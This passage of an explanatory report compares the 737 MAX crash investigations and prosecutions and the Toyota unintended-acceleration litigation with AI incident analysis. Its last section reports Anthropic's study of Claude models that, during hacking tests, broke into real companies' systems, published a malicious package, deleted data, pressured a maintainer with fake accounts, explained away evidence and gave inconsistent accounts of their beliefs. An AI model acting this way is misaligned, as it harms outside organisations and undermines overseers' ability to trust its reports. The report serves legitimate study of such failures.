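| 06:31:43 | First officer | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |

By the last row the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute from an altitude of little over 3,000 feet.

### The same aircraft the night before

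KNKT could compare two flights of one aircraft with the same bad sensor, much as Hood had compared two switches. The evening before the crash, another Lion Air crew had flown the aircraft out of Denpasar in Bali with the control column shaking and the nose repeatedly dropping. Their captain gave control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and concluded that his own were wrong. When a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, warned that the aircraft was diving, the captain cut power to the trim motor. The crew flew on to Jakarta for about an hour and a half, trimming by hand.

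So the sensor and MCAS together did not make a crash inevitable. But the comparison is imperfect, because the Denpasar crew had an extra person in the cockpit, and KNKT thinks the captain probably knew that mechanics had just replaced the left sensor. A crew without those advantages might easily have taken longer to respond.

That flight was also a missed chance to find the fault. In the maintenance log the captain reported the disagreements in speed and altitude and a warning light, but left out the shaking column, the runaway stabiliser and the trim cut-off. He also returned the cut-off switches to normal. In Jakarta an engineer flushed the air lines that feed the speed and altitude instruments, tested them and released the aircraft. The troubleshooting instructions for those two alerts called for a visual inspection of the angle-of-attack sensors but not a check of their readings, so even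 an engineer who completed every step would probably have missed the error.

KNKT called the decision to continue to Jakarta "highly unusual". Boeing knew of 27 cases since 2001 in which a 737's stall warning had gone off during or shortly after take-off. Crews turned back in 18 cases, diverted in three, and flew on to their destination in five, including this one.

### Nine contributing factors and no single bad part

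KNKT did not name a root cause. It listed nine contributing factors in roughly chronological order, without ranking them:

1. Boeing made assumptions about how pilots would respond to malfunctions. They followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong.
2. Because of those assumptions, and an incomplete review of the alerts that would go off together, reliance on a single sensor seemed acceptable and met the certification requirements.
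3. That reliance left MCAS vulnerable to one false reading.
4. Manuals and training gave pilots no guidance on MCAS.
5. An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on this aircraft.
6. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor.
7. Nobody caught the error when mechanics fitted the sensor, and KNKT could not determine whether they had tested it properly.
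8. The previous crew's log entry left out the shaking column and the runaway stabiliser.
9. The accident crew could not manage the alerts, the repeated MCAS commands and the radio calls. Their weaknesses in manual flying, checklists and communication had already shown up in training.

KNKT defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. This definition is looser than but-for causation, so a board can list both the radio calls and the sensor without claiming that either was decisive. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, took the list to mean that Boeing was the catalyst of a disaster that would not have happened without the other factors.

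An investigator who had to pick one faulty component would pick the sensor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), the workshop, Xtra Aerospace, miscalibrated it during refurbishment, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, revoked the company's repair certificate on the day KNKT published its findings. The sensor's fault resembles a manufacturing defect. Calibrating the sensor correctly would have saved Flight 610 but not Flight 302, which had a different sensor and the same software.

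The fifth factor is an ordinary software error. Boeing intended the disagreement alert to work on every MAX, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional display. An inspector comparing the code with its intended design could have found that error, but would have passed MCAS because it read the intended sensor and moved the stabiliser as far as Boeing had specified.

The fault in MCAS was in the reasoning behind its specification. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS command as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to notice the nose dropping and trim against it. The Lion Air captain did this for six minutes. But Boeing had not properly considered that the sensor failure that set off MCAS would also shake the control column and make the displays disagree, leaving the pilots to diagnose several apparent problems at once.

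MCAS therefore had a design defect, and its recall population was every 737 MAX. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet in March 2019. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once for each high reading, and leave pilots enough control to overpower it. Boeing could make these changes without knowing which workshop had caused the fault in which sensor.

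### Flight 302 and the argument over its pilots

The Ethiopian crew had warnings that the Lion Air crew lacked, because after the first crash Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin on false angle-of-attack readings and the FAA had issued an emergency directive. On Flight 302 the stall warning began just after take-off, and MCAS acted once the flaps were retracted. After its second command the pilots cut power to the trim motor, as the Denpasar crew had done. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the stabiliser stopped them from turning the trim wheel by hand. They restored power to the motor, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after take-off.

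The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives one probable cause, repeated MCAS commands triggered by a false sensor reading. The NTSB agreed that MCAS played a part but wanted the probable cause to include the crew's handling and the airline's preparation. It took what it called "the unusual step" of publishing its comments because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out of the report (NTSB, 2022). The French BEA raised similar objections. The two sides also disagreed about the sensor. According to *U.S. safety experts dispute Ethiopia 737 MAX crash findings*, the Ethiopian bureau found no evidence of damage in flight, such as a dead bird near the flight path, but the NTSB pointed out that searchers had never recovered the sensor.

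The Ethiopian bureau did respond on the crew's role, arguing in a passage quoted by Aviation Week's *French, U.S. Investigators* that an abnormal enough situation "can lead to a total loss of understanding" and that the shaking column had badly disrupted the pilots' teamwork. That is plausible and matches the Indonesian findings. It is less convincing as a reason to leave the crew out of the probable cause, since thrust and speed affected whether the trim wheel would turn.

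Institutional interests could have influenced either view. The Ethiopian bureau answers to the transport ministry of a government that owns the airline, and the NTSB is an agency of Boeing's home country. The French objections carry some weight because the BEA's home country is a base of Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, and the BEA had no obvious reason to excuse Boeing. All sides accepted the sequence of events on the data recorder and the need to redesign MCAS, but they disagreed about which of several but-for causes the official one-sentence finding should include.

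### What Boeing's pilots told the regulator

The criminal case concerned a much smaller matter than the design of MCAS. The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group decides how much training pilots need before they move to a new version of an aircraft. Boeing wanted that training to be light, because airlines would save money if 737 pilots could fly the MAX without simulator training. Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, dealt with the group on Boeing's behalf and asked it to leave MCAS out of the training material. He argued that MCAS operated only in conditions that airline pilots would not meet in normal flying.

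In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, including those just after take-off. The Evaluation Group did not learn of the change in time, and its 2017 report on MAX training omitted MCAS.

In January 2021 the U.S. Department of Justice (2021) charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and signed a deferred prosecution agreement with it the same day. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Evaluation Group about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, which AINonline's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) divides into $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

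Even on the prosecutors' account, this deception bears directly on only one of KNKT's nine factors, the missing guidance for pilots. The charge did not include lying about the single sensor or the hazard rating. Yet the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), an appeal ruling in the case, attributes the crashes simply to "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS. That description fits a case about withheld training information better than it fits the findings of the crash investigations.

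### Why the jury acquitted Forkner

Prosecutors indicted Forkner in October 2021. He was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges over the MAX. The court dismissed two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts before trial, which left four counts of wire fraud.

To convict Forkner, the jury had to find that he knew about the change to MCAS and withheld it to deceive. Engineering records could prove that Boeing had made the change, and the Lion Air recorder showed what the changed software did in 2018, but neither could show what Forkner understood in 2016. The prosecutors' best evidence was a chat from November 2016, reproduced in Boeing's agreement, in which Forkner told a colleague that MCAS was now active at low speed in the simulator and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

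Most of that message helps the prosecution, but its last word helps the defence just as much, because if he had misled the FAA without knowing it, those earlier statements were not fraud. The case then depended on what he did afterwards, and prosecutors alleged that he kept quiet on purpose. His lawyers state in Gerger Hennessy Martin's *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), slides from a legal conference, that Forkner never learned of the March 2016 change and that the FAA did know. The defence explained the chat by saying that the simulator had been malfunctioning. According to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*, it also argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the new software.

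On 23 March 2022, the jury acquitted him on all four counts after less than two hours of deliberation. Aviation Week's *Former 737 MAX Chief Pilot Did Not Deceive FAA, Jury Finds* overstates the verdict, since an acquittal means only that the prosecution did not prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. FLYING reports that one juror saw the affair more as a corporate and regulatory communication failure.

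That reading resembles Valukas's account of scattered knowledge at GM. But prosecutors in the GM case could point to a dated meeting where senior staff heard about the switch. The Boeing employees who changed MCAS certainly knew about the change, but to prove fraud, prosecutors had to show that someone who was deceiving the FAA also knew.

### The case against the company

Under US law, a company can be guilty of fraud if an employee commits it on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Forkner's acquittal might therefore seem to have weakened the case against Boeing. When the Justice Department later moved to drop the charge, it cited the verdict as evidence that a trial would be risky.

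Judge Reed O'Connor, who presided over both the Boeing and Forkner cases, called the claimed risk "unserious". He noted in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) that Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the conspiracy. He added that Forkner's main defence, that he was a scapegoat for a wider corporate failure, was close to the government's own case against Boeing. The confession is the stronger point, because bad corporate culture does not by itself show that any employee meant to deceive. Without the confession, prosecutors would have faced much the same argument about knowledge again.

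The charge lasted nearly five years. In October 2022 O'Connor ruled that relatives of the dead counted as crime victims, which required him to find that the conspiracy had led to the crashes. He reasoned that an honest account of MCAS would have led to better training, and that better training would have prevented both accidents. The second claim is harder to accept than the first, because the Ethiopian crew had received Boeing's bulletin.

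In May 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because it gave the company a veto over the independent monitor. In May 2025 the department instead signed a non-prosecution agreement, with terms worth $1.1 billion, that let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant. O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He wrote that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed for public safety, but that precedent did not let him overrule a prosecutor who had acted in good faith.

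The Fifth Circuit refused to intervene on 31 March 2026. It held that the families' challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered, because Boeing's breach had already released the government from it. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), their lawyer complained that the same court had turned the families away in 2023 for coming too early. In April the families asked the full court to review the decision (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026).

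In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, so juries had to decide only the amount of compensation, not what anyone at Boeing knew. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports one such award, from August 2026. Claims of deception are still harder because they depend on proving what people at Boeing knew. Subsidiaries of the airline Norwegian accuse Boeing of overstating the MAX's safety to sell them aircraft, and that same month they asked a court to order the questioning of a former Boeing executive. Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* reports that they want to know what Boeing's top leaders learned while the aircraft was in development.

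## Why the cause of Toyota's unintended acceleration stayed disputed

Investigators worked out how GM's switch and Boeing's MCAS failed, but nobody has worked out what happened in many of the Toyotas whose drivers said the car had sped up by itself. Floor mats that trapped the accelerator pedal and pedals that stuck are both well-established mechanical causes. The dispute is about whether the electronic throttle was also a cause. Its software could conceivably fail for half a minute, cause a fatal crash, and work normally again once the car had restarted. Of the product cases, this one is closest to an AI incident because the suspected failure is rare and leaves almost nothing to examine.

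### The undisputed causes

A pedal that sticks or gets trapped by a floor mat holds the throttle open after the driver lifts their foot. Investigators can check for both problems after a crash because the mat and the pedal are usually still in the car. The floor mats drew wide publicity in 2009, after a family of four died in a crash in San Diego, according to the Associated Press. Toyota's 2009 and 2010 recalls did not cover the 2005 Camry, Insurance Journal reports, yet that model became the focus of the argument about software.

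The throttle is a valve that lets air into the engine, and more air means more power. In older cars, a mechanical linkage connected it to the accelerator pedal. From the 2002 model year, the Camry instead had sensors on the pedal, a computer that calculated how far to open the throttle, and a motor that opened it. A fault in the electronics could therefore, in principle, open the throttle without the driver touching the accelerator. A driver who pressed the accelerator while meaning to brake would also open the throttle, and the two cases would look much alike afterwards.

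### What NASA tested and how it worded the result

In 2010 NHTSA asked NASA engineers whether Toyota's electronic throttle could cause unintended acceleration in real use. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) begins with drivers' complaints. NHTSA received 426,911 complaints about all makes between 2000 and 2010. The team classed 9,698 of them as unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those concerned Toyotas. Such reports were rare, at about one per 100,000 vehicles a year.

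Complaints did not rise consistently as Toyota introduced the electronic throttle in one model after another, but they rose after publicity. This is evidence against a common electronic fault, but weaker evidence against a very rare one, because reporting is voluntary and NASA warned that such data cannot give accurate rates.

In the typical complaint, the car accelerated for seconds or minutes, stored no error code and never did it again. NASA could not find a Toyota that repeated the behaviour, so the team looked for ways in which it might happen:

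- **Software.** The team ran automated checking tools over more than 280,000 lines of code from the 2005 Camry, built models of the throttle functions, and compared the models with test rigs and real cars. It found no path through the code that would open the throttle unprompted.
- **Radio interference.** It exposed six cars bought from complainants to fields of 100 volts per metre and more, where certification typically requires about 30. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up.
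- **Pedal sensors.** In one complainant's pedal, the team found a tin whisker, a thin metal crystal that had grown between two contacts and partly short-circuited them. The short could make the car jumpy, but the throttle closed when the driver released the pedal. Opening it without the driver would take a second fault of just the right resistance at the right moment. Warranty records showed no sign of the error codes that such faults would normally leave.

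NASA's testing "did not find" that the electronics were a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers described. But NASA added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur" and "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing can show that software this complex has no errors. The team also noted that the car had no way to record what its software was doing before an incident.

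Politicians and Toyota ruled out an electronic cause, although NASA had explicitly declined to support a claim that strong. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period." According to WardsAuto, a Toyota executive said the company had designed and tested the electronic throttle system to ensure that real-world uncommanded acceleration "cannot occur".

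### A software task that stops running

In 2011, lawyers suing Toyota expected to hire up to 12 of their own experts to read the code for as long as a year, at a cost of up to $1.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota agrees to reveal computer code in sudden-acceleration cases* (2011). Michael Barr, a specialist in software for machines, led a team that spent about 18 months studying the code in a secure room in Maryland. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe the failure he suspected.

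The Camry's main processor ran 24 programs, called tasks, which were all meant to keep running. The public record calls the most important one Task X, because the court kept its real name confidential. Task X read the accelerator pedal and calculated the throttle angle. In Barr's account, it could fail as follows:

1. A bug or a stray electrical event changes a value in the computer's memory.
2. The altered value stops the operating system from running Task X, which engineers call task death.
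3. The accelerator pedal no longer has any effect. The throttle stays at the last angle that Task X calculated, or moves to another if the corruption has also changed the stored command.
4. A separate task goes on driving the throttle motor, so the engine keeps producing power.
5. The main fail-safes do not respond, because they are part of Task X.

Engineers deliberately shut down the task in test cars. In one test, a Camry with its cruise control set to 68 mph passed 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

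NASA had considered a similar scenario and thought the car was protected against it. Barr says NASA thought this because it had incomplete or wrong information about several safeguards. NASA, however, described its access to the design and code as unrestricted.

| Safeguard | NASA's information | Barr's finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second copies of critical values, to reveal corruption | Always kept | None for the throttle command |
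| Error correction in the main processor's memory | Present | Absent |
| Peak use of the stack, a memory area that corrupts its neighbours if it overflows | 41% | 94% |
| Code of the monitor chip that checks the main processor | Not supplied | Reviewed, and unable to detect every malfunction |

These specific claims about the code weaken NASA's reassurance more than Barr's complaints about the code's general quality do. For example, he counted over 80,000 violations of an industry coding standard, but software can violate such a standard thousands of times without ever making a car accelerate by itself.

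Barr made a good case for general causation, showing that the car can accelerate out of control if Task X stops running in certain circumstances. His slides include no car in which the task stopped without an engineer stopping it, and no estimate of how often that would happen on the road. More testing could not easily fill this gap, because 24 tasks that can each be running or stopped give 2²⁴ combinations, or about 16.8 million, even before anyone varies the speed, the pedals or the moment of failure.

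### The Bookout verdict

*Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013) reports that an Oklahoma jury in October 2013 was the first to hear extensive expert testimony about Toyota's source code. The case, *Bookout v. Toyota*, concerned a 2005 Camry that sped down a motorway exit ramp in 2007 and crashed, badly injuring the 76-year-old driver and killing her passenger.

Barr told the court that he could not identify the specific software defects with certainty. He argued for Task X largely by ruling out other causes. Nothing in the photographs suggested a trapped pedal, inspections found no mechanical fault, and a witness described the driver as alert and braking. The car also took longer to stop than it should have with the throttle closed. Koopman (2014), another of the plaintiffs' software experts, cites 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that the throttle was open while the driver braked.

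Toyota blamed the driver. In a related case, *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2013), it also argued that pressing the brake properly always closes a frozen throttle, so task death cannot produce a runaway car. The monitor chip works this way if Task X dies while the driver's foot is off the brake. But Barr pointed to tests in which the driver was already braking, even lightly, when the task died. The chip then acted only after the driver had lifted their foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car.

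The software explanation for *Bookout* works only if the task stopped running while the driver was braking and the driver never fully released the brake pedal afterwards. Both are plausible for someone slowing down on an exit ramp, but no record could confirm either, because restarting the car cleared any evidence of the failure.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The parties settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers told Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a safety consultancy critical of Toyota, that jurors had been ready to punish the company.

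Barr felt vindicated by the verdict, but it is weak evidence about the engineering. A civil jury needs only to find a claim more likely than not, and this one had to choose between two sets of paid experts whose key documents outsiders could not read. In a mailing-list discussion of the trial transcript, *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, one contributor observed that Barr had apparently established defects in the code, which left Toyota to argue that the defects were not active during the accident. Neither Toyota nor Barr could prove whether they were.

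### Proving a defect without finding the bug

Courts faced this problem long before cars had software. Under the malfunction doctrine, a claimant can use circumstantial evidence to prove that a product was defective without identifying the flaw. The evidence must show that the product failed in a way that normally points to a defect and that other causes are unlikely. The Restatement includes a version of this rule, and the European Union has recently written presumptions of defect into legislation.

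Courts can let a claim proceed even when the part alleged to be faulty has been destroyed. In a 1978 Georgia case, a tyre blowout had destroyed the section that the claimant believed was faulty. The court let the claim proceed because a manufacturer would otherwise escape liability whenever a defect destroyed the evidence that it existed.

Judge James Selna, who was overseeing the federal lawsuits against Toyota, applied that reasoning to software on 7 October 2013, in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices, & Products Liability Litigation*. The ruling concerned Ida St. John, who was 83 when her 2005 Camry hit a school in Georgia in 2009. She testified that she had stopped at a junction, and that the car "just went wild" when she took her foot off the brake.

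Her case was harder than *Bookout* to explain by task death. If Task X dies while a car is waiting at a stop sign, the throttle should freeze almost closed, so something else would have to open it. Barr's team believed it had found a bug that could open it fully by resetting the throttle angle to 84 degrees. The report on this bug arrived after the deadline for expert evidence, and Selna struck it. In October he barred all the experts from discussing the bug because they could have tested it and had not.

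That left no expert who could identify the defect that caused the crash. Selna let Barr explain how software tasks stop running and why the fail-safes might not respond, but did not let him tell the jury that software had caused the collision. Selna reasoned that several faults could have caused it, but that the link between any of them and this crash was too tenuous. He also barred Barr from testifying about whether St. John had pressed the wrong pedal. Later the same month, according to *Embedded Expert* (2013), Barr told the Oklahoma jury that the *Bookout* driver had not pressed the wrong pedal and that a software malfunction had caused the accident.

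Selna still let St. John's estate go to trial on its claims that the design was defective and that Toyota had failed to warn drivers. The Camry did not record software failures, and he concluded that Georgia's highest court would not require a claimant "to trace the untraceable".

Toyota objected that Georgia courts do not accept a malfunction alone as proof of a defect. In one Georgia case, a truck's brakes had failed, but a bad repair or a heavy trailer might have caused the failure. Selna replied that the dispute here was whether the car had malfunctioned at all. If jurors believed that St. John had not pressed the accelerator, they would have ruled out the main competing cause. They could reach that conclusion from her testimony and the other evidence, without an expert.

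The argument's weak point is its reliance on the driver's memory. Someone who presses the wrong pedal by mistake thinks they are braking, so sincere testimony fits both pedal error and a software fault. A verdict for the estate would not have identified the fault either, because the estate's experts also argued that corrosion had made the throttle valve stick, a problem unrelated to Task X.

The comparison with the tyre is also imperfect. The blowout destroyed the suspect material, whereas Toyota's code survived and experts read it for months. The state of the computer's memory at the time of the crash was lost. Selna's conclusion still seems fair, because Toyota had designed a system without a log of software failures, and St. John could not have created one.

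### What Toyota admitted to prosecutors

In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to defer prosecution on one charge of wire fraud for three years. In the agreement (U.S. Department of Justice, *Toyota Motor Corporation*, 2014), the company admitted misleading US consumers about two safety problems that each caused a type of unintended acceleration.

The two problems were the floor mats and the sticking pedals. Toyota admitted that it had tried to limit its floor-mat recalls although the danger affected other models (Safety Research & Strategies, 2014). According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Toyota made the misleading statements in autumn 2009 and early 2010. Eric Holder, the attorney general, said that Toyota had known about the safety issues and had given Congress inaccurate facts, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Toyota Motor Corp. will pay $1.2B to settle acceleration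 probe*. The judge who accepted the settlement urged prosecutors to keep pursuing the individuals responsible.

The settlement therefore does not support Barr's theory, though people sometimes cite the two together. Prosecutors could compare Toyota's statements about mats and pedals with what its staff knew at the time. To charge Toyota over its claim that uncommanded acceleration "cannot occur", they would have had to prove that the claim was false and that someone at Toyota knew it. Even proving it false would have been difficult, because the government's own experts had found no electronic cause.

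The agreement also provided for an independent monitor to review Toyota's handling of accident reports and the accuracy of its public safety statements. At least one owner wrote to the monitor about a crash that, he said, Toyota's inspection had failed to attribute to a mat or a pedal (Safety Research & Strategies' *Unfortunate Chapter Continues* quotes the letter). He was right that the recalls would not have prevented such a crash, but an unexplained crash is not evidence of a software fault in particular.

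### How much a Camry resembles a language model

The Toyota case shows that failures in physical products, like failures in AI models, can be hard to trace. Two expert teams read the Camry's source code and still disagreed about whether the software was a likely cause of accidents. Investigators face a similar difficulty with a model that misbehaves once in 100,000 uses, because testers cannot cover every situation and a clean test result does not rule out a rare fault.

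Still, Barr could identify the task that controlled the throttle, show that its output lacked a backup copy, and describe a repair. He proposed that the monitor chip restart the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. People had written the code for stated purposes, so an expert could say where it failed to meet them. Nobody can yet locate the fault and describe a repair in this way for most failures of a language model, because a model's weights have no labelled section for a decision such as whether to delete a database.

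AI systems are easier to investigate in another respect. The 2005 Camry kept no data from before a crash, so nobody could recreate the state in which Task X might have stopped running. Investigators can rerun a saved AI session many times to estimate how often it fails. Barr never had such a failure rate, and the PocketOS case lacked this test. The test requires a saved record, and keeping one is a design choice for an AI company, as it was for Toyota.

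Some safeguards work even if the cause of a failure stays unknown. NASA noted that a brake override, which closes the throttle whenever the driver brakes, protects against mechanical, electronic and software faults. NHTSA considered requiring one. Railway's delay on deletions offers similar protection.

The malfunction doctrine will probably be harder to apply to AI models. Everyone agrees that a car should not accelerate when the driver is braking, so if a jury believes the driver's account, it has found a malfunction. When a chatbot gives harmful advice, the parties may disagree about what it should have written. Other causes are also harder to rule out, because the user's own words helped produce the answer.

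## How Anthropic separated a model's disposition from a faulty test environment

Anthropic had saved the records of test sessions in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. In 2026 it could use those records to come close to recreating the models' state, which nobody could do for the computer in a crashed Camry. Anthropic first blamed the break-ins mainly on a badly configured test environment. Six weeks later, after rerunning parts of the records with small changes, it concluded that the models had misbehaved as well.

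### Four break-ins during security tests

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can hack, often with capture-the-flag exercises. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises in which the break-ins happened. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts limited where the models could look for the flag.

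Anthropic started searching its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, adds a fourth, from January.

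| Model | Runs | What happened | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, a public software repository; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model entered a security company's database | PyPI removed the package within an hour; the session later timed out |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took a real company for the fictional target of nearly the same name, copied user data and deleted records | In the run that Anthropic studied most, the company's system stopped responding |
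| Internal research model | 1 | Lost its practice target when the machine shut down after 24 hours, then broke into an unrelated company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Made its own target unreachable by accident, could not end the task because of another configuration error, then entered an outsider's system | The session used up its budget of text |

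The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours and lacked the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's released models. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. Anthropic examined the Opus 4.6 incident less closely than the others and left it out of its main experiments.

### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the scaffold a model runs in, and an alignment failure is a model acting against its developer's intentions.) It argued that a model told it is offline may reasonably mistake real systems for simulated parts of the exercise. The models kept describing the internet as simulated in their chains of thought, which seemed to confirm this. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the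 newest of the three, had stopped on its own once it recognised a real company.

Part of that diagnosis still holds. Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed, which makes the open connection a but-for cause of all four. But the open connection only explains how the models could reach strangers' computers, not why they attacked. For the reason, Anthropic had relied on the models' own statements, which have the same weakness as the "confession" of the agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

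Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) already listed two alignment problems alongside the operational failure. The September assessment calls them biased reasoning, meaning reading evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness, meaning continuing a task even when that could do harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said.

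The known facts about the three original incidents changed little between July and September. The July account already mentioned that Mythos 5 had reasoned early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but had then found reasons to dismiss the concern. By September, Anthropic had tested whether such statements could be taken at face value.

A separate incident also counts against a purely operational explanation, because a mistakenly open connection cannot explain it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to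 a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it.

### Reading the chain of thought

Anthropic mainly examined what the models did and the reasoning they wrote beforehand. Mythos 5's reasoning classified 72% of its tool outputs as part of the simulation and, for another 27%, did not address whether the output was simulated. It clearly labelled only three outputs, about 1%, as signs of the real internet.

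To test whether the model could recognise such evidence at all, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. The gap was smaller for the internal research model. While it was testing whether its internet was real, it treated 31% of the evidence as real in its reasoning, compared with 66% for a separate copy.

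The gap for Mythos 5 somewhat overstates the bias. Mythos 5 had been told in its prompt that it was offline, so it had reason to need more evidence to believe otherwise than the copies, which had not read that prompt. The copies were also answering a direct question that was not part of the original run. But Mythos 5 explained away some very strong evidence. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors, and it took the correct calendar year, 2026, as a sign that somebody had staged the environment.

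This method is limited because a model does not always write down everything that influences its next action. A careful reader can show that the model's stated reasons were bad, but not that those reasons caused the action.

### Asking the model

Anthropic also cut the records at chosen points, inserted a question from a human and collected the answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 of roughly 1,880, and was near zero when the model published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real kept growing.

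The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to ordinary questions and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. Some of these answers contradict each other, so they cannot all be honest reports of one belief.

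Anthropic found that the wording of a question had a large effect on the model's answers, which limits what any single answer can prove. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had authority to access the real company's system. When next asked who had granted that authority, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had none. The second question largely implies its own answer, so the concession is weak evidence of what drove the attack.

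### Looking inside the model

Anthropic used two interpretability tools to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. One tool turns activations into a paragraph of plain English, and the other measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually precede a given word.

For 234 actions, Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the plain-English description contained a signal that the environment was real. The word-matching tool found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Both results suggest that the model's stated confidence may have hidden some doubt.

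Neither result is strong evidence. The tool that writes descriptions can make things up, and the other returns only scores for single words. Some descriptions of Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions mentioned "building a justification for continuing". That phrase may be less damning than it sounds, because the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and the description may just summarize that text. Anthropic treats this evidence as inconclusive by itself, and the September diagnosis would be almost as strong without it.

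### Replaying the record with one thing changed

Resampling means running a model again from a saved point in a record, usually after editing the record, to see how often it acts the same way. It comes closer than the other methods to a but-for test, because it involves removing or adding a factor and counting what happens. Anthropic's procedure had four steps:

1. Choose a point shortly before the action in question.
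2. Change one thing in the record, such as a line of tool output or an instruction.
3. Run the model many times from that point. If a replay continues for several turns, another Claude model invents the tools' replies.
4. Have a model grade each replay, and compare the rate of the action with the rate in unedited replays.

The results weaken the most reassuring part of the July diagnosis. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Its good behaviour in the original run may have been mostly luck. Anthropic adds that a model unlikely to stop at any one moment may still stop eventually. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the decisions are correlated, it might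 continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The same technique also produced evidence that the test environment was partly at fault. In another set of replays, Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model then quit every time within four turns of losing its target. So the lack of an exit was probably a but-for cause of that break-in too, and test designers can fix it without changing the model. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times in its original run, but the command for doing so did not work.

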